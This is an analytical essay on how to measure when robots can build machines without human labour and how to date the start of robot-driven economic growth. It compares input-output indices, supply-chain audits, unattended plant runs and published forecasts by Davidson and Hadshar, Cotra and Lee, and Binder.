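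Software is harder to include because official accounts treat much of it as an investment, so the programmers' hours don't appear in *A*. They would reappear in *D* as firms replaced old software, but Binder's *D* covers only equipment and structures. With that matrix, a plant that replaced 50 machinists with software written by 20 programmers would seem to have eliminated all 50 jobs. An index of human labour needs a version of *D* that includes software and, for the same reason, research and design.

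Counting jobs instead of hours causes a smaller error. Employment in metalworking machinery fell by 40% from 1987 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing*, while hours fell by 44%, because average annual hours per job fell from 2,080 to 1,937. The bureau's employment data also combine a survey of employers, which counts jobs, with a survey of households, which counts people, so a self-employed welder with two businesses may count once while an employee with two jobs counts twice.

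The detailed tables are also late, and in 2026 Binder still had to use those for 2017. The bureau produces annual tables between these benchmarks, and by September 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input-output matrix* had data up to 2022. But it fills in much of the detail by applying the benchmark's proportions to coarser annual data, so if machine builders suddenly bought many more robots and fewer castings, the annual tables might show only part of the change.

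Hours and output data arrive much sooner, and the bureau had published 2025 figures by June 2026. A provisional index could therefore update *l* every year, keep the latest available *A* and *D*, and revise the results when new tables came out. It would quickly show people leaving an industry but would be slow to show changes in what that industry buys.

### Other indicators

Simpler indicators are available, and some are quicker to collect, but each can move for reasons unrelated to the human work in a machine.

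The share of parts made in-house rises if a robot maker buys its gearbox supplier, even if everyone at both firms keeps working. It can also fall while labour is being saved. In metalworking machinery, the Economic Policy Institute counted 70 supplier jobs per 100 direct jobs in 2003 and 108 in its later estimates. Changes in industry classifications may account for some of the increase. But if the increase is real, machine builders relied more on suppliers while their own hours per unit fell.

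**Robots per worker in machinery industries.** The ratio rises when firms lay people off, whether or not robots have taken over their jobs. Makers of metalworking machinery employed 262,600 people in 1987 and 151,900 in 2025. If the number of robots had stayed the same, robots per worker would have risen by 73%. The ratio can also leave out automation, because a lathe that loads its own metal bars may replace an operator but doesn't count as a robot.

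The wage share of a machine's price doesn't reliably track the labour used to make it. If a $100,000 machine contains $30,000 of wages and more expensive chips raise its price to $130,000, the wage share falls from 30% to 23% with no change in the work. If automation halves the hours per machine while hourly pay doubles, the share stays the same at a given price. In growth models with an elasticity of substitution of one, the hours in each machine can keep falling towards zero while the wage share stays constant.

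Surveys of automation usually measure how many firms use a technology rather than how much work it does. Suppose 90 of 100 machine builders each install one robot that stacks boxes and saves 1% of their hours. A survey would show 90% adoption, but total hours would have fallen by less than 1%. If one very large firm automated nearly everything instead, hours could fall much further with only 1% adoption. A survey of human hours per finished machine would avoid this problem, as well as the vague definitions behind the percentages companies report.

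Robot counts and adoption surveys could still provide an early warning, since firms must install machines before those machines can replace workers. They would be most useful for deciding which industries to examine more closely.

### Auditing a single supply chain

An audit of one product could take months instead of years. The auditor would choose a widely used capital good, such as a servo motor or a machining centre, and ask its manufacturer and main suppliers how many hours of labour go into each unit. The total should include the hours worked by contractors, remote operators and repair staff, and a share of the hours spent on design. The auditor could use industry averages for the remaining suppliers.

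Suppose a machine sells for $100,000. Its builder reports 300 hours of work and $60,000 of purchases. The auditor visits 20 suppliers that account for $45,000 of those purchases. They report 350 hours of their own work and $20,000 of purchases from other firms. That leaves $15,000 of parts from suppliers the auditor did not visit and the $20,000 that the visited suppliers bought from other firms. If the tables give an average of 14 total hours per $1,000, the remaining $35,000 contains another 490 hours. The total is 1,140 hours, of which the auditor has measured 57% directly.

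The example assumes the purchases already include a charge for worn-out machines and buildings. If they don't, the auditor must separately add the labour that went into making them. The auditor must also avoid counting a part twice when one audited supplier sells to another.

Repeating the audit every year would show which jobs were disappearing and which had moved to another firm. A single product may not be representative, particularly if the manufacturer has volunteered its most modern plant, so it would be better to draw several at random from the index's basket and keep the same ones each year, even if some manufacturers lose interest. Suppliers may not want to reveal their labour hours to customers, who could use them to estimate the suppliers' profit margins, so an independent auditor may have to collect the figures in confidence.

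### Timing how long a plant can run alone

A timed unattended run tests what a plant can do without people, including work that accounting records describe poorly. Observers stock the plant with materials, send everyone out, and record how long it keeps producing goods that pass inspection. This test could have settled whether FANUC's machining cells could run alone for 720 hours or only 72.

Besides the length of an unattended run, observers should count the hours people work before and after it, along with any help they give remotely. Suppose a plant normally uses 3 hours of human work per gearbox. It then runs alone for 100 hours and makes 200 gearboxes, but people spend 150 hours preparing the machines beforehand and 50 hours afterwards repairing them and sorting out defective parts. No one was in the plant during the run, but each gearbox still took an hour of human work, a third of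 the usual amount.

Longer runs test whether the plant can handle different jobs. A weekend run may need only a full supply of metal and empty bins for the finished parts. Over a month, machines must replace worn cutting tools, clear jams and correct for gradual losses of accuracy. Over a year, motors and bearings fail, so the plant also needs spare parts and something that can fit them. If people make those parts elsewhere, the total should include their hours.

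A run could eventually include several plants. For example, a foundry, a bearing works, a motor factory and a machine builder could supply one another for six months, with driverless trucks carrying the goods. The organisers would list everything that entered the group from outside and estimate the human hours in it, as in an audit. If the group also built and installed a working copy of one of its production lines, the test would cover construction and commissioning, which a run in an existing factory leaves out.

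## When the start of robot-driven growth should be dated

A group of plants that copied one of its own production lines without human help would show that labour closure was possible, but not that robot-driven growth had begun. Output might already have been accelerating for years while people still did part of the work, or the automated plants might be too few to affect the economy. Forecasters have focused on different events, including the moment AI starts directing human workers, a faster rise in the number of robots, and the point at which AI could survive without people. The start date could move by more than ten years depending on the event chosen and how much people invest.

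### A boom built by people

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to have three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines take over construction. AI-directed labour comes first because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI could advise each of them in real time, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

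Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and AI advice could bring most workers close to that level. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and better planning could close much of the gap. The number of manual workers could also double as people moved out of office jobs. Multiplying these gains (2 × 3 × 2) gives 12, which they round to 10.

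Commenters on the Forethought note disputed several of these numbers. One thought that many office workers would rather live on unemployment benefits or a basic income than take up manual work. Another suspected that the estimate was too low because it assumes productivity follows a normal distribution, which makes workers many times better than average very rare. A third thought the stage was unnecessary because AI could run existing machinery directly.

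The estimate also barely accounts for machines. A power station's output depends mainly on its turbines, and better-directed staff can't get ten times as much electricity out of them. Most of a tenfold increase would therefore require more equipment and buildings, which people would have to make. If Davidson and Hadshar are even roughly right about the gain, growth in the stock of capital goods could start to accelerate while factories still depended on human labour.

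Binder expects something similar even if AI that can do all human work arrives suddenly. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Rising employment at machine builders could therefore be an early sign of robot-driven growth.

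### The doubling time of robots

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the explosion, once robots begin to replace workers, by how long the number of robots takes to double. When they wrote, the latest doubling had taken six years. At the pace of 2025, the next would take about eight, although factories installed 11% more robots that year than in 2024, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

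Forethought's note tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year with present-day robots and abundant AI labour. An appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years". People would help to build the first robots, and companies could convert existing factories instead of starting from nothing. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

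Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to become cheaper as production grows. If costs fall as they have in the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double after every three doublings of the robot stock. If the stock initially doubled in one year, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take 18 months.

A fall in the robot doubling time from eight years to one would be easy to notice, but it could happen long before robots mattered much to industry. A small stock can double quickly. The number of RepRap printers, for example, doubled every three months between 2008 and 2010. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that robot doubling times won't match the growth of industry at first, because people will far outnumber robots. They expect that robots will eventually be numerous enough to drive industrial growth, probably before robots do all physical work.

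### Whether AI could survive without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a much stricter milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. This means AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep increasing their own numbers if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

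Self-sufficiency is close to labour closure but not identical. If the law required human inspectors in factories that robots could staff alone, AI could be self-sufficient without labour closure. An economy could also have labour closure without self-sufficiency, if it made this year's machines without people but could not cope when its mines ran out. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, specifies that a self-sufficient AI population would have to keep finding new sources of power and raw materials.

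Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee doubts that current humanoids come close to matching human hands, which combine many touch sensors with precise movement, or human bodies, which can work for decades. A robot isn't worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies, even after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities.

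Lee's main evidence is how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the conversation, Lee visited a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunches along the pavement, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough in hardware. Waymo's driverless cars work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

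Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their hardware. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so an AI that could control them well would have robots available to use. Cotra expects a general method to take over many physical tasks at about the same time, as happened with coding, conversation and essay writing. AI might also bypass today's robots by inventing small machines based on biology, though Lee thinks this is less likely to happen soon.

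Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can supply, which makes it profitable to train AI on what its workers know. A capable AI could also learn a new task by trial and error.

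Evidence from 2026 supports Lee's view on robot bodies, since Tesla was still struggling with fragile hands and UBTECH's humanoids worked at half human speed or less, but it doesn't settle which limit will last longer. Starship and Waymo are also imperfect comparisons for a chip plant, where a successful robot could be far more profitable than one that delivers food.

Lee and Cotra's disagreement over the last few tasks to be automated matters most for dating the start of growth. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to bring parts or make repairs. These people would have to be in many different places, such as in a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space under a building. Cotra asked whether AI could instead sustain itself with a few thousand unskilled people who took instructions through earpieces. Lee thought an AI could direct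 a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

Lee's scenario allows a lot of growth, because machines that did 95% of the work could raise output up to 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by 40 years on the date of self-sufficiency and still agree on when robot-driven growth would begin.

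### How long growth takes to show after full automation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that machines can do all the work from year zero and calculates what happens next. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* begins with a simple version in which investors put part of each year's GDP into a separate, fully automated industry. This industry reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled when the automated industry produces as much as the old economy, which takes

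*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*i*) / *g*

years. Here *g* is the automated industry's growth rate, *k* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and *i* is the share of GDP that outsiders invest.

Suppose *g* is 0.6 and *k* is 3. If outsiders invest 13% of GDP, which is about what the United States spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in 12.5 years. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only eight years because the automated industry soon grows mainly from its own output. But with 0.1% invested, the automated industry would produce only about 1% as much as the old economy after five years.

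The full model divides the economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and how much new equipment it receives. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, people's consumption can't fall below today's level, and net exports stay fixed. The "turnpike theorem" implies that a planner with a long enough horizon should first move towards the fastest-growing mix of products, whatever the final goal, much as a driver on a long journey detours to reach a motorway.

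In all three of Binder's scenarios, the output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which Binder uses to represent energy and the size of the whole economy, take much longer. The table shows how many years the output of utilities takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

| Scenario | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
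| Free labour, plants operate as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With robot and computing costs, plants operate as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With robot and computing costs, plants operate around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The delay occurs because machinery makes up a far smaller share of output today than it would in an economy growing as fast as possible, so there are too few machine builders to equip everyone else at once.

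In an invented example, machine builders make $100 billion of equipment a year and can double their capacity by keeping one year's output for themselves. Doubling the power supply takes $1,000 billion of equipment. If the builders sold everything to power companies from the start, doubling the power supply would take ten years. If they kept everything for three years, they could then make $800 billion a year and equip the power companies in another 15 months, for a total of four and a quarter years. Under this faster plan, machinery output doubles in the first year, but electricity output doesn't start to rise until the fourth.

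The power sector also needs a lot of equipment per dollar of output and is already large, so the planner has relatively little other capacity to redirect to it. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Most of the country's $50 trillion of buildings and equipment is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

All the figures in the table assume that new equipment starts work immediately. If there is an average wait of four to six months, the first doubling of utilities takes about four years instead of 2.4, even with plants running around the clock. With a six-month wait and at most half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year wait and investment limited to 30% of output, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

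These dates could be too early, because the model assumes that investors redirect capital at once and that automated construction works well from the start. They could also be too late, because the model begins with today's mix of industries. The economy may shift towards making machines before full automation arrives, which would shorten the delay.

Counting humanoids would suggest much faster growth than measuring electricity output. In the model, the number of humanoids passes 20 million around the fourth year. Forethought's note estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000, so reaching 20 million would take nearly eight doublings. Electricity output would have doubled only twice by then, even with plants running around the clock.

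### The case for dating growth from labour closure

Labour closure is the point at which a shortage of workers can no longer limit machine production. No particular level of electricity or robot production marks a change of this kind.

Closure also comes before most of the output it makes possible. On Binder's path, a government that waited for electricity to double would recognise the change two to seven years late. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether advances in computing and AI were bringing the economy close to a sharp acceleration in growth, and concluded that they were not. One sign would have been faster productivity growth across the whole economy. But the result of such a test could also be negative in the year of closure, when the new machines had barely affected total output.

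Measures of output can also give false alarms. China's stock of industrial robots doubled in the three years to 2024, but that doesn't show that its industry needed much less human work to make each machine. An investment boom can multiply factories for several years by hiring more workers, until there are no more workers to hire.

### Problems with the closure criterion

The main objection to dating the start from closure is that growth may speed up well before then. If people kept the last 5% of the work, as Lee thinks they may in many jobs, closure would never happen, and even a 20-fold expansion driven mostly by robots would have no start date.

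"Nearly complete" closure would need a numerical threshold, and the choice could move the date considerably. Human hours per unit would take about 15 years to fall from 5% of their original level to 1% if they fell by 10% a year, but just over two years if they halved every year. Neither level is a natural threshold, because any remaining human labor still limits output if machines can't make up for it.

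Closure could also happen with little investment. The automated industry that received 0.1% of GDP had complete closure from the first day, but total output took more than twelve years to double. Companies may also have too few customers to expand, as FANUC often did. Cotra expects competition to prevent a long delay, arguing in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her argument is strongest for chips and data centres, and weaker for cement works and mines.

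Trade makes it unclear whose loop has to close. A shortage of workers at foreign suppliers could still hold back a country that had automated all its own work, so the measure has to include the labor hours that went into imported parts.

A global average would have the opposite problem. Suppose a group of countries that makes 5% of the world's capital goods reaches closure and needs no imports. The average human labour per machine worldwide might fall by only about 5%. If the group then doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would outproduce the rest of the world combined in just over four years. The most useful unit is a group of countries or firms that can supply one another, whether or not it follows national borders.

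People might also recognise closure only in hindsight. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and no one is sure how hard the few remaining people would be to replace. Detailed input–output tables take so long to publish that an official estimate of total human labour could be years late. Even timely data might not show whether 1% of the original labour remains or none. A trial run without people would give a clearer answer for the plants involved, but not for suppliers outside the trial.

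### A two-part criterion

Another approach is to require that human labour per unit of new capital goods falls fast while growth in the stock of capital goods accelerates. The first condition could be that an index of total human hours per unit, including hours in imports, falls by at least 10% a year for three years. The second could be that the stock of equipment and buildings in the capital-goods sector grows faster in each of those years than in the year before. Total capital would be a poor measure because houses, shops and offices would hide a rapid rise in machinery.

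Neither change is sufficient on its own. Hours per machine can fall in a shrinking industry that closes its least efficient plants, and the capital stock can grow faster because firms hire more people. The table applies the criterion to several real and hypothetical cases.

| Case | Human hours per unit | Stock of capital goods | Has robot-driven growth begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC's robot plant, 1981 | Far lower in that plant | No general acceleration | No |
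| RepRap printers, 2008–2010 | No evidence of a fast fall | Printers multiplied, other machines did not | No |
| Full automation with 0.1% of GDP invested | Near zero in the new industry, little changed overall | Hardly changes at first | Not yet for the whole economy |
| Full automation on Binder's path | Falls to zero | Machinery accelerates within months | Yes |
| AI-directed human labour | Falls fast | Accelerates if firms build more plants | Yes, but the label may be wrong |

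AI-directed labour is the hardest case. If AI made each worker six times as productive, as Davidson and Hadshar's factors of two and three imply, hours per unit would fall by 83%, and the economy would pass both parts of the test without any new robots. The gain would happen only once, but it could keep hours halving every year for about two and a half years, nearly the length of the test. Audits of individual supply chains could show whether machines had taken over tasks or the same people were doing them faster.

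Ordinary catch-up growth could also pass this test. A poorer country that replaced old workshops with modern imported equipment might cut its hours per machine by 10% a year and build factories at an accelerating rate. The test should therefore also require the index to fall below the lowest level any country had already reached for the same goods.

The test could also miss the first months of a real explosion. If high prices brought old, inefficient plants back into use, as Binder's account suggests they might, average labor hours per machine could stay level or even rise while the newest factories needed almost no workers. Separate figures for new plants would help, and would also reveal a small automated industry doubling every year long before it affected national averages.

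Three years is a long wait if output doubles every year, since output would be eight times as large by the end. But statisticians could then backdate the start of robot-driven growth to the first year in which both changes appeared, much as economists often identify the start of a recession months after it happened.

The date of labour closure would still be worth recording separately, because growth that meets the two-part criterion might not last. If hours per unit fell to a tenth of their original level and then stopped falling, a shortage of people could end robot-driven growth after 3.3 doublings, before labour closure was reached.
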